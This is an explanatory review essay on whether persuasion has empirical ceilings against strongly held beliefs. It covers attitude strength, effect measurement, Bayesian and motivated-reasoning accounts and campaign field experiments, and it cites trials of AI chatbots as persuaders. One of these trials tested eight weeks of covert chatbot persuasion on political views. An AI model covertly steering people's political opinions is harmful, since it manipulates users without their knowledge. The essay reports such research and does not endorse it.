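# Are There Empirical Ceilings on Persuading People Against Strongly Held Beliefs?

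## What counts as a ceiling, and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion is the use of messages to change what people believe, favour or do. Psychologists and political scientists have studied it in experiments for decades, and in the past few years many have tested AI chatbots as persuaders. A recurring question in this work is whether persuasion has a ceiling, an upper limit that it cannot exceed even with better arguments, more skilled speakers or more repetition. The question matters most for strongly held beliefs, since a persuader who can only move people on matters they hardly care about has limited power.

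*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a trial in which one open conversation with a chatbot moved people's views on a universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) by a large amount, while eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot hardly moved them. These results are compatible because everyone in the open condition met a sustained argument, while many people in the covert condition never did. Quoting only one of them as a measure of "how persuadable people are" would therefore be badly misleading.

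### Strongly held beliefs

Two people can give the same answer to a survey question but hold that view with very different strength. Itzchakov and Haddock (2026), in *Attitude strength as a novel predictor of willful ignorance*, imagine two people who would both say yes if a pollster asked whether they oppose animal testing. Bryant finds the practice unpleasant and avoids products tested on animals when he can, while Jordan sees a profound moral violation, has researched the subject at length and goes to protests.

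Psychologists call this difference attitude strength, an attitude being a person's overall evaluation of something. In their handbook chapter *Attitudes*, Tormala and Rucker (2025) define strength by durability (the attitude resists attack and lasts) and impact (it guides behaviour and thinking). This definition is a problem for anyone looking for a ceiling, because if a strong belief is defined as one that resists persuasion, then "strong beliefs resist persuasion" is true whatever experiments find, and any belief that changes doesn't count as strong.

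Researchers can avoid this problem if, before presenting any message, they measure the features that usually predict durability. One is certainty, which *Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty* (DeMarree, Petty and colleagues, 2020) defines as a person's own judgement that an attitude is valid, clear or correct. Another is importance, or how much the person cares about the attitude, which tends to rise when the issue touches self-interest, core values or a group the person identifies with. Researchers can also check stability directly by asking the same question several times before the experiment starts. A strongly held belief is one that a person holds with high certainty, or regards as personally important or part of their identity, and it is usually stable over time.

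Tormala and Rucker report only modest correlations among these features. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* (Luttrell, Petty and Briñol) describes mixed evidence that certainty and ambivalence predict how stable political opinions are. Strong attitudes can also change, and *Attitude Strength* (Petty, Siev and Briñol, 2023) cites recent research in which some persuasion techniques may work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. Moral appeals are a likely example. In a recycling study that Tormala and Rucker describe, people whose attitude had a moral basis were persuaded more by a moral argument against it than by a practical one, while people whose attitude had a practical basis were persuaded more by the practical argument.

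Many persuasion experiments record none of this. They use the distance of a person's first answer from the middle of the scale, as Velez and colleagues did, because that number is already in the data. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologist John Bassili, people with more extreme views on job quotas, pornography laws and hate speech did yield less when an interviewer raised counterpoints. But in the 1960s William McGuire found that people endorsed truisms such as the value of daily toothbrushing in extreme terms and then were easily swayed by arguments against them, apparently because they had never had to defend them. An answer of 50 out of 100 is also ambiguous, since it can come from someone who does not care or from someone who cares a lot and feels torn. Distance from the middle also affects how far an answer can move. Someone who starts at 3 and hears an argument for the policy can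 move up 97 points, so an analysis by extremity mixes up how firmly people hold a view with how much room they have to move on the scale.

Two kinds of audience come up repeatedly in this literature. Motivated audiences are people with a stake in keeping their view, such as partisans, activists or believers in a conspiracy theory. Elite audiences are people whose decisions or expertise carry unusual weight, such as legislators, officials, judges and domain experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) recruited championship debaters to persuade ordinary survey participants, so it provides evidence about elite persuaders but not about elite audiences.

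### Measuring an effect

Suppose a city plans to charge cars for entering the centre. A researcher recruits 2,000 residents who oppose the plan and asks each to rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. The average answer, the baseline, is 30. A computer then splits them at random into two halves. Campaigners phone one half to argue for the charge. The other half, the control group, get a call about library opening hours. Two weeks later everyone answers the question again, and the average is 38 in the campaign group and 35 in the control group.

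The campaign group rose by 8 points, but the control group rose by 5 without hearing the argument, so the campaign did not cause the whole rise. Smog may have been in the news, or some residents may have been in a bad mood during the first survey and later returned to their usual answer, which statisticians call regression to the mean. This drift is especially a problem when the persuader always argues against a person's starting view, because it then runs in the same direction as the persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, used such a design and warn that their before-and-after changes are not clean causal estimates. Comparing the campaign group with the control group does give a clean estimate, because residents were assigned to the two groups at random. Here the estimate is 38 − 35 = 3 points.

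That figure of 3 is the intent-to-treat effect: the average effect on everyone the researcher assigned to the message, whether or not they received it. Now suppose only half of the campaign group picked up the phone. If the call changed nothing for people who never answered it, the other half must have produced the whole effect, and so

effect among those reached = intent-to-treat effect ÷ share reached = 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 points.

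If some of the control group had also heard the argument, the divisor would be the difference between the shares of the two groups that heard it. Comparing people who picked up with people who did not would be a mistake, because people who answer calls from strangers probably differ in other ways too.

"Percentage point" can mean one point on a 0–100 agreement scale, as above, or one person in a hundred changing their answer to a yes-or-no question. If 20% of the control group and 22% of the campaign group now rate the charge above 50, the same campaign has an effect of 3 points in the first sense and 2 in the second. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in the group. With an SD of 25, the campaign's effect is 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12 SD. In a group of like-minded people the SD might be only 15, and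 the same 3 points would be 0.2 SD. The open conversation in the basic-income trial had an effect of 0.36 SD, which was about half a point on a five-point scale and 21 people in every hundred on a yes-or-no version of the question. A small shift on a scale can change many people's yes-or-no answers if they were already close to switching.

### Survey experiments and field experiments

The phone campaign is a field experiment, a randomised trial in people's ordinary surroundings, where they can ignore the message. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, usually for pay, and place the message inside the questionnaire. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British participants rated a policy, exchanged at least two rounds of messages with an AI that argued for a set position, and rated the policy again. The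 researchers measured the effect as the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Most research on AI persuasion has this form, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) call "enforced exposure" in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) draws on the political scientist John Zaller to distinguish survey experiments from field experiments. People must first receive a message and then accept it before they change their minds. A survey experiment ensures that people receive the message and measures whether they accept it, while a field experiment measures the combined effect of both steps. Survey experiments are therefore better for studying what a conversation can do once it happens, but poor for predicting what a campaign will do in a city.

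The gap between the two designs probably widens as beliefs get stronger. Itzchakov and Haddock cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which people preferred information that agreed with them, especially when their attitude was important to them, tied to their values or held with certainty. Strong beliefs therefore make people less likely to receive opposing information as well as less likely to accept it, and a survey experiment doesn't capture the first effect. But survey experiments can also underestimate persuasion. As Velez and colleagues point out, participants talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot, while a chatbot outside the survey could build trust and return to the subject for weeks.

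### Five things "ceiling" can mean

The simplest ceiling is the end of the answer scale. A person who already agrees at 95 out of 100 can rise by at most 5 points, however good the argument. In the data, this measurement limit can look like psychological resistance. In the debater trials, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began with fairly low agreement and 3.7 points among those who began with fairly high agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues think a lack of room on the scale may partly explain the difference. For one set of their 2025 trials, they chose ten issues with moderate public support to avoid both ends of the scale.

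Most experimenters think of a ceiling as a limit on the average effect of one exposure, meaning the most that a single message or conversation can do across a group. An average effect of ten points might mean that everyone moved by ten, or that a fifth of the group moved by fifty and the rest stayed where they were.

So the average effect can have a low ceiling even if there is a high ceiling, or none, on how far any amount of exposure can move one person. The ceiling for an individual is the hardest to study. The effect on a person is the difference between what she believes after receiving the messages and what she would have believed without them, and only one of those outcomes ever happens. Trials can compare groups, including quite narrow ones, but they cannot observe that difference for any one person.

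A ceiling on duration limits how long a change lasts. It can be low even when the immediate effect is large. In the debater trials, AI's average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. A ceiling on reach limits the share of intended targets who meet the message. Better arguments do little to increase reach, and Hackenburg and colleagues write of AI that "superlative persuasive capability does not imply limitless reach".

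The last few of these multiply together. In the city example, the campaign reached half of its targets and moved them by 6 points, an average of 3 points across the whole group. If a third of that lasts until the council votes, 1 point is left. A persuader skilled enough to move people by 12 points would double that figure, and so would getting every target to answer the phone.

### Why trials cannot prove a ceiling

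An experiment tests particular messages on particular people. Its best result is only a lower bound on how far persuasion can go, because an untried message might work better. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes this argument about AI capabilities in general, saying that tests cannot set an upper bound because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the best a system can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one testing set-up unless it states how the testers drew the ability out. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that "this model cannot do X" is only as good as the effort behind the test. Persuasion experiments have a further limitation, since beliefs might have shifted more with other participants or on another topic.

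One ceiling proposed in AI persuasion research has already failed to hold in general. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models of very different sizes write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues, and tested the messages in a survey experiment with 25,982 adults. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's size, or about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase. Returns diminish fast on a logarithmic curve, but the curve never goes flat, and adding nonlinear terms to the statistical model gave no sign of a departure from the logarithmic trend. The researchers argued for an "imminent ceiling" at roughly 12 points because larger models seemed to persuade better mainly by writing coherent, on-topic text more reliably, and the largest already did that perfectly.

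They added that models trained to persuade might go higher. The next year the same group replaced the short message with a conversation, and persuasion rose by 41% with one model and 52% with another. They estimated that an AI combining every tested advantage would reach 15.9 points, but the participants were British and the issues were different, so the figure is only loosely comparable with 12. Making models bigger had stopped adding persuasion when they only wrote short, coherent messages, but readers could still be persuaded further.

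In a second case, coaching championship debaters for about eight hours raised their effect by only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. AI moved the same kind of listener further, so human data alone could have made listeners seem closer to their limit than they were. AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human message length and writing speed, so the debaters' limit seems to have depended a good deal on how fast a person can write.

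Trials can still provide evidence for a ceiling, though not proof, if the effect levels off as the persuader's skill, the dose or the model's capability rises. A plateau alone is weak evidence. The interval on the coaching result leaves room for a gain of 2.5 points, nearly a third of what the debaters achieved without coaching, so even that plateau is not firmly established. The case is stronger if the estimates are precise enough to rule out gains of that size, if people still have room to move on the scale, and if different kinds of persuader, improved in different ways, all level off at about the same effect size. The cause of the plateau also matters, because it may lie in the message or the messenger rather than in a limit on how far the audience can be persuaded. Testing for a ceiling on what repeated exposure does to one person requires a separate design in which the dose rises over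 weeks or months, because diminishing returns from improving a single conversation don't show what a twentieth conversation would do.

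## Why theory expects limits, and where those theories disagree

No trial can rule out that an untried message would work better, so anyone who believes in a ceiling also needs a theory of why more effort would eventually stop increasing persuasion. Psychologists and political scientists have several theories, most of which predict that strong beliefs will move less than weak ones. But the theories give different reasons for this resistance, so they differ on whether more evidence or a more trusted speaker would overcome it.

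### Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that fixes how far a person should revise a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a belief is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false. Suppose three people differ in how sure they are that a drug works. A trial then gives a poor result, which is three times as likely if the drug is useless as if it works. All three trust the trial, so each divides their odds that the drug works by 3.

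| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 25 points |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 | 86% | 9 points |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 33 to 1 | 97% | 2 points |

The person at 99% gave the evidence as much weight as the person at 50% did. A researcher who saw only the two answers from the person at 99% might well conclude that she had ignored the trial.

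She has not reached a ceiling either. If further independent trials gave equally poor results, her belief would fall from 97% to 92%, 79%, 55% and then 29%. The fifth trial would lower it by 26 points, compared with 2 for the first. Hearing about the same trial five times should not have this effect, because she learns nothing new after the first time.

A probability combines certainty and extremity, since someone at 99% is both very sure and near the end of the scale. For attitudes towards a policy, political scientists often use a version of the model that separates them. Each person has a best guess with some uncertainty around it, and their new view is an average of that guess and the evidence, weighted towards whichever is more precise. Suppose two people both rate a policy at 80 out of 100 and see evidence that puts it at 20, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the first person's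 rating is just as uncertain, he moves halfway, to 50. If the second person's rating has a standard deviation of only 5 points, she moves to about 76. They started with the same rating, which is another reason not to use distance from the middle of the scale as a measure of attitude strength.

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019) works through a case in which people, unlike those discussed so far, distrust the evidence. A group of climate sceptics puts the chance that climate change is real at 1%. They think scientists would report warming with probability 99% if it is real and 98% if it is not, so a report of warming moves them only from 1% to 1.01%. If they had given the report a likelihood ratio of 3, they would have moved to almost 3%.

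A Bayesian can therefore barely change their mind because of a strong prior belief or because of distrust. More evidence overcomes a strong prior, but a second report from the same scientists moves these sceptics as little as the first. Coppock also reviews formal models in which Bayesians who interpret evidence even slightly differently never come to agree. Distrust can set a ceiling on how far one source persuades a particular listener, though other sources may persuade that listener further.

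The Bayesian account has a mixed record of describing real people. In experiments from the 1960s, participants saw coloured balls drawn from one of two urns and judged which urn they came from. They revised their beliefs in the right direction but not as far as Bayes' rule requires. A deeper problem is that the rule doesn't specify how people should interpret evidence. Coppock shows that any shift in belief, even one in the wrong direction, is consistent with Bayes' rule under some interpretation of the evidence. Researchers can therefore test the account only after they have established how people interpret the evidence.

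### Motivated reasoning and the backfire effect

In 1990 the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people sometimes reason to find an accurate answer, and sometimes want a particular answer and look for reasons that support it. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge applied this idea to politics in 2006. Students in their experiments rated arguments for their own side of the gun control debate as stronger, spent longer reading the opposing arguments and listed more objections to them. When the students could choose what to read, they chose sources that shared their views.

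Dan Kahan, a law professor, explains resistance to evidence mainly by group loyalty. His *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)* uses a simple Bayesian model to describe how this loyalty affects reasoning. In his view, people give evidence more weight when it suits the group that defines their identity. This can be sensible, because one citizen's opinion on climate change has no effect on the climate but may affect her standing among friends.

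On this account, people resist changing strong beliefs because they have more to protect. In the strongest version, contrary evidence makes those beliefs firmer. Taber and Lodge thought they had observed this effect. Coppock objects that their students chose what to read, so gun-rights supporters mostly read arguments for gun rights and may have been persuaded by them.

The best-known evidence came from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in 2010. They had 130 students read a mock news story about a speech by President Bush on Iraq. Some versions included a correction saying that investigators had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. When they repeated the experiment a few months later with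 a simpler question, the correction worked on conservatives. It still failed among conservatives who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, but only eight right-of-centre participants had named it.

Journalists and scholars believed the backfire effect was general. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, notes that it appeared in only two of the five original studies and judges it extremely rare. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues and found no correction that backfired. An earlier draft, described by Poynter (2016), covered 36 issues and reported one backfire, again on Iraqi weapons.

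Defenders could reply that the issues in these tests, though prominent in the news, were not the ones participants cared about most. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, met this objection by asking people for their most deeply held political positions and having an AI language model write arguments about each one. Brief, balanced arguments did not make people more extreme. In a third experiment, a paragraph arguing against the person's position somewhat weakened the attitude. People became more extreme only when the model attacked their position with vitriol, as they did in both experiments that tested this. A calmer version in one of those two experiments had no such effect, so hostility seems to matter more than disagreement.

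The failure of the backfire hypothesis doesn't refute motivated reasoning, though. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist Andrew Little says it was a mistake to think that motivated reasoning leads to backfire. He expects it to weaken the effect of information instead. In his formal model, from *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022), voters' wishes push their beliefs apart and make them respond less to how well a politician performs. That would lower the average effect of a message without ever reversing it, much as a strong prior belief or distrust of the source would.

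A few researchers have found ways to separate the influence of what people want to be true from that of what they already believe. In Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020), participants estimated a figure about immigration, crime or another political topic, choosing a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A source then told them that the answer was higher or lower than their estimate. A Bayesian would learn nothing about the source's honesty from this message, but participants trusted sources more when the message favored the answer they preferred.

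In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) tested for motivated reasoning by varying the order of evidence, which should make no difference to a Bayesian. Participants learned which party's supporters backed a ballot measure either before or after reading reasons for or against it. Endorsements from their own party swayed them strongly but equally in either order, so there was no sign that party loyalty had biased how they read the reasons. In a second study, the researchers assigned people to argue for or against a measure. Those who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it when they learned their side after reading the information, and nearly 12% more likely when they learned it before. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning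 than ordinary voters. If so, they could be harder to persuade than the members of the public who take part in most experiments.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in *Bayesian or biased?* that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to what an unbiased Bayesian would believe. This contradicts another common claim, that clever people are better at defending what they want to believe.

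People can also accept a fact without changing their attitude. Nyhan describes studies in which partisans accepted unwelcome facts but shifted the blame for them, and *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) describes the effects of corrections on attitudes as negligible. One explanation in that paper is that the corrected facts had little to do with why people held the attitude. If so, the effect on attitudes might be weak because the corrections addressed the wrong belief.

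### Receiving and accepting

John Zaller, whose model underlies the distinction between survey and field experiments, thought that paying attention to politics has two opposing effects on persuasion. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better able to recognise and reject those that conflict with their values. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it times the chance that they accept it if it is received. Suppose inattentive people receive 10% of messages and accept 80% of those, moderately attentive people receive half and accept half, and the most attentive receive 90% and accept 10%. Their chances of being persuaded by a message are then 8%, 25% and 9%. Moderately attentive people are the most likely to change their minds, because the inattentive miss most messages and the most attentive reject most of those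 they receive.

Zaller also argued, in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, that people answer a survey question by drawing on whatever considerations come to mind, so accepting a message adds to the considerations they already hold. Someone with three considerations in favour of a policy and one against is 75% in favour, and one more against lowers that to 60%. Someone with thirty in favour and ten against is also at 75%, but one more against lowers that only to 73%. David Broockman, a political scientist, used similar reasoning in an interview with The Ringer to explain why one new adjective was unlikely to change minds about Donald Trump after years of coverage. The model also predicts that persuasion fades, since a consideration comes to mind easily just after a person hears it and less easily a month later.

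Nyhan's explanation of why false beliefs last fits this account better than backfire does. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Most never received the correction, so whether they would have accepted it hardly mattered. After Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had returned to its earlier level. The correction came once, while politicians and commentators kept repeating the claim that he was born abroad.

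The two steps above predict that a message will reach few inattentive people and that few engaged people will accept it. Coppock lists Zaller's model among those that predict backlash, but these steps don't produce it, because someone who rejects a message keeps the view she already had.

### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock argues from his experiments that persuasive information moves nearly everyone in the same direction and by about the same amount, whatever view they started with. He says these experiments cannot reveal what goes on in people's heads. A typical op-ed or video moves people by around 5 percentage points or 0.1 SD, and a third to a half of that remains ten days later. When he and his colleagues showed a flat-tax op-ed to the public and to policy professionals, Democrats and Republicans in both groups moved towards the author's view.

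The strong form of the claim is that everyone moves by exactly the same amount. Coppock considers this false but thinks the differences rarely matter politically. The weak form is that information does not move groups in opposite directions, and none of his experiments contradicts it. Long-term polls also often show groups moving in the same direction. Between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose in all 19 groups the Pew Research Center tracked. It rose by 30 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans, but relative to where each group started, it rose more among Republicans (90% against 70%), so whether two groups moved "by the same amount" depends a good deal on the scale.

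The Bayesian example shows this too. The three people who heard about the drug trial moved by 25, 9 and 2 points, which is far from parallel, even though each divided their odds by the same number. Coppock's results don't conflict with this, because he mostly compares parties, and a party contains many people with weak views on any given policy. Two parties could each move by 5 points while their most certain members hardly moved. His findings are therefore good evidence against backlash but only weak evidence about people with strongly held beliefs. Velez and Liu's third experiment tests such beliefs more directly, since it targeted positions that people had named as their deepest commitments.

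Coppock sets aside group cues, signals of which side supports what. In *Conversation Among Critics*, the political scientist John Sides asks how often real messages arrive without them. He also points out that, outside experiments, the parties have moved apart on many issues. Little replies that this could happen even if everyone responds to information in the same way, because partisans see different information. Velez and Liu also cite a 2023 study by Tappin, Adam Berinsky and Rand in which messages worked nearly as well when people learned that their party's leader, Trump or Biden, disagreed with the message. So group cues probably don't cancel the effect of information, although they may well outweigh it when people hear them every day.

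### Vigilant listeners

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people are much harder to fool than most accounts of propaganda imply. His argument, developed with Dan Sperber and others under the name epistemic vigilance, starts from evolution. If speakers could routinely mislead listeners, listeners would do better to ignore everyone, and communication would die out. Because people still listen to each other, they must have ways of filtering what they hear. They compare a claim with what they already believe, judge whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to lie, and weigh the arguments. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier adds that people who cannot do this properly tend to reject new claims by default.

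On this view, the limit comes from how listeners filter claims, so a more eloquent speaker gains little. Good reasons and earned trust should still work, even against strong beliefs. Vigilance resembles Bayesian updating by someone sceptical of sources in this respect, and it differs from motivated reasoning because listeners filter claims to keep their beliefs accurate.

The small effects in Coppock's experiments fit this view. Other findings fit it less well. Nyhan cites studies in which people rated headlines as more accurate merely because they had seen them before, and Coppock argues that false information persuades much as true information does. McGuire's experiments with truisms about toothbrushing show that the filter can stop very little when nobody has ever challenged a belief.

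In the debater trials, AI moved people further than championship debaters did. Any limit that vigilance puts on persuasion in a single conversation must therefore be higher than what those debaters achieved.

### Careful thought and lasting change

The accounts so far mainly address how far people move. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, also predicts how long the change lasts. In this model, people who are able and motivated to think about a message judge its arguments, which is called the central route. People who are distracted or uninterested rely on cues such as the speaker's reputation, which is called the peripheral route. Change by the central route should be larger and last longer, because people have connected the new view to other things they know.

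Personal importance gives people a reason to think hard, so simple cues should do little to change a strongly held belief. But thinking hard can also produce counterarguments. The model therefore predicts that persuasion will be difficult in these cases but will last when it succeeds.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to raise elaboration by having people take part in a conversation. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, on immigration and on schools, the AI model GPT-4 either wrote a single message or held a six-turn exchange. Most versions moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, and conversation had no clear advantage over one generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points. This counts against the idea that interaction by itself adds much, but later trials by Hackenburg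 and colleagues found a substantial gain from conversation. Argyle and colleagues measured attitudes straight after the exchange, so they tested the prediction about size but not the one about duration. The debater trials offer a hint about duration, because AI's effects there did not fade faster than human ones. They might have done so if AI had relied more on superficial cues.

### Tests that would separate the accounts

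Nearly all of these theories predict that contrary evidence will shift people's beliefs slightly, so observing a small shift does not decide between them. Giving people more evidence helps less than one might expect. In a 2010 study by David Redlawsk and colleagues, small amounts of unwelcome information had no clear effect, and larger amounts moved people towards it. The researchers interpreted this as a tipping point at which motivated reasoners gave in. But the person who began at 99% shows the same pattern without any motive to resist, moving by 2 points at first and by more than 20 later.

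A better test would ask people in advance how likely a piece of evidence would be if they were right, and how likely if they were wrong. Researchers could use those answers and each person's prior belief to calculate how far that person ought to move. If people move less than that only when the evidence is unwelcome, motive is the likely cause, but if they fall equally short when it is welcome, they are just slow to update, like the participants in the urn experiments. Their answers would already reflect any distrust of the source. People might still adjust those answers to protect the belief, which is why Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a clean test has to manipulate the motive itself. Little and Nunnari's order test comes close, but they chose ballot measures that divided both parties, and few participants are likely to have held strong views on those.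 Someone should repeat it on issues that participants say they hold strong views on.

Researchers could test Zaller's account by offering a message to some people and requiring others to read it, at every level of political engagement. If highly engaged opponents don't change their views even when they have to read the message, the obstacle is acceptance. If they change as much as everyone else, Coppock is right about them, provided the researchers group people by how certain they are of the belief and how important it is to them, as well as by party.

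Testing the vigilance and elaboration theories requires varying the message and the setting. To test vigilance, researchers could have a plain speaker and a highly skilled one each present weak and strong arguments. If skill makes weak arguments persuasive, listeners are less vigilant than Mercier believes. To test elaboration, they could compare two groups whose beliefs initially change by the same amount, one after thinking carefully and the other while distracted. Petty and Cacioppo's model predicts that the distracted group will have lost more of the change some weeks later.

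## Field experiments on voters

Field experiments during election campaigns let researchers study persuasion among people who did not sign up to hear a message. The campaign chooses whom to approach and what to tell them, and an opponent is usually campaigning at the same time. Most American voters favour one of the two main parties, so asking them to vote for the other party's candidate often means arguing against a view tied to their identity. Few of these experiments measure how strongly voters hold that view, but they probably come closer to testing strong beliefs than most survey experiments on policy do.

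### Contact before a general election

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns and added nine of their own. The 40 covered mail, phone calls, doorstep canvassing, leaflets, and television and online advertisements. Contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect close to zero on which candidate people supported. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that this contact persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they thought the data could support was one in 175.

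This evidence was weakest on personal contact. Only eight of the earlier studies had tested calls or visits close to an election, and their average effect of −2 percentage points had a standard error of 1.7, so it was compatible with a modest benefit or a sizeable harm. Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, a national canvassing organisation, during the 2015 and 2016 elections. Most of their new studies followed the same design. The organisation mailed registered voters an invitation to a series of online surveys on many subjects, without mentioning canvassing. It then assigned respondents to a persuasive visit or a visit about something else. Canvassers opened both kinds of visit with the same words and changed the subject only after confirming who was at the door. The researchers then compared the people in each group who had come to the door.

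This design addresses the possibility, central to Zaller's model, that voters aren't persuaded because they never receive the message. Everyone in the comparison had spoken to a canvasser. In the persuasive version, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter's family and which candidate the voter preferred, then described the candidates' records on that issue.

Across the experiments that measured support in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the effect was −0.005 SD, with a standard error of 0.020. In a close two-candidate race, 0.02 SD is about one percentage point, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2.2 to 1.7 points. Pooling all the late studies of personal contact, old and new, gave an estimated effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

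Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation. The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, nearly three times the average for primaries in the earlier studies. It also raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016. The two sides' efforts did not cancel out either, because an opponent who doesn't know which voters were visited cannot respond only to them. Saturation with doorstep appeals is also unlikely, since the vast majority of voters in the competitive races had received no other persuasive visit.

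These studies, however, measure the effect of one more contact. If a full campaign consists of dozens of contacts that each move 0.3% of voters, their combined effect could decide an election without any individual trial detecting it. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge this and suggest randomising entire campaign strategies across districts.

### Two exceptions

Persuasion sometimes worked in general elections, for example when candidates held unusually unpopular positions and campaigns spent heavily on identifying which voters to target. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who supported abortion rights. Many of these supporters did not realise that the Republican senator did not consistently share their position. The group mailed this information only to supporters, and the mailing shifted their vote by 3.9 points (interval 1.2 to 6.6).

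The Oregon mailing persuaded people without changing their strongly held views on abortion, by informing them that their vote conflicted with those views. A campaign can do this only with voters who have such a conflict, and they have become rarer as Americans' views on issues have come to match their party's. The campaign also has to identify these voters, which is hard because most voters don't answer surveys.

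In 2016 Working America ran an experiment to find such voters. Its North Carolina canvassers left a leaflet attacking the Republican governor over a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters appeared to move towards his opponent and white voters away from her or him. The organisation had not foreseen this, and it then removed many white voters from its lists. In Ohio, after similar retargeting, its canvassing seemed to move the presidential vote by 2.75 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.2. That estimate compares changes over time in people the canvassers did and didn't reach, which requires stronger assumptions than a randomised trial. Kalla and Broockman warn that all these exceptions could be flukes. In a brief for campaigners, *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, they are more upbeat and report that in one state this kind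 of targeting produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition.

The other exception is early contact. Kalla and Broockman found four trials that measured its effect immediately and again later. In three of them, researchers also tested the same kind of contact close to the election. The figures are percentage points of support for the campaign's candidate.

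| Contact and race | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, US Senate (Ohio) | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislature (Washington) | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

The television trial, which Alan Gerber and colleagues published in 2011, tested advertising by Rick Perry's campaign for governor. It provides the best evidence of decay because its later estimate is precise enough to rule out a remaining effect of more than about 2.5 points. The mail and Washington estimates are much noisier, and their intervals are wide enough that the whole original effect could have lasted. Early contact also didn't always work initially. When Working America canvassed for the same Ohio Senate candidate in early June, the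 immediate effect was 0.01 SD.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to the course of a campaign. Months before an election, a canvasser or an advertisement can raise something voters have not been thinking about. Later, voters hear every side's arguments in the news and return to the choice that fits their existing loyalties, so reminding them of one argument adds little. This may explain why late contact fails, but it explains the television result less well. That effect disappeared within a week, many months before the election, so simple forgetting seems more likely.

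### Advertisements that people had to watch

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck report 59 survey experiments run over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. They showed 34,000 Americans either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. They chose 49 political advertisements that campaigns were spending money on or that journalists were discussing.

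On average, an advertisement moved people's rating of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and their intended vote by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on intended vote was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Coppock and colleagues found little sign that these averages hide large effects on particular people, or large effects in opposite directions, as many researchers had suspected. Attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones. People in battleground states, who see far more political advertising, responded much like people elsewhere, and independents were no easier to move than partisans.

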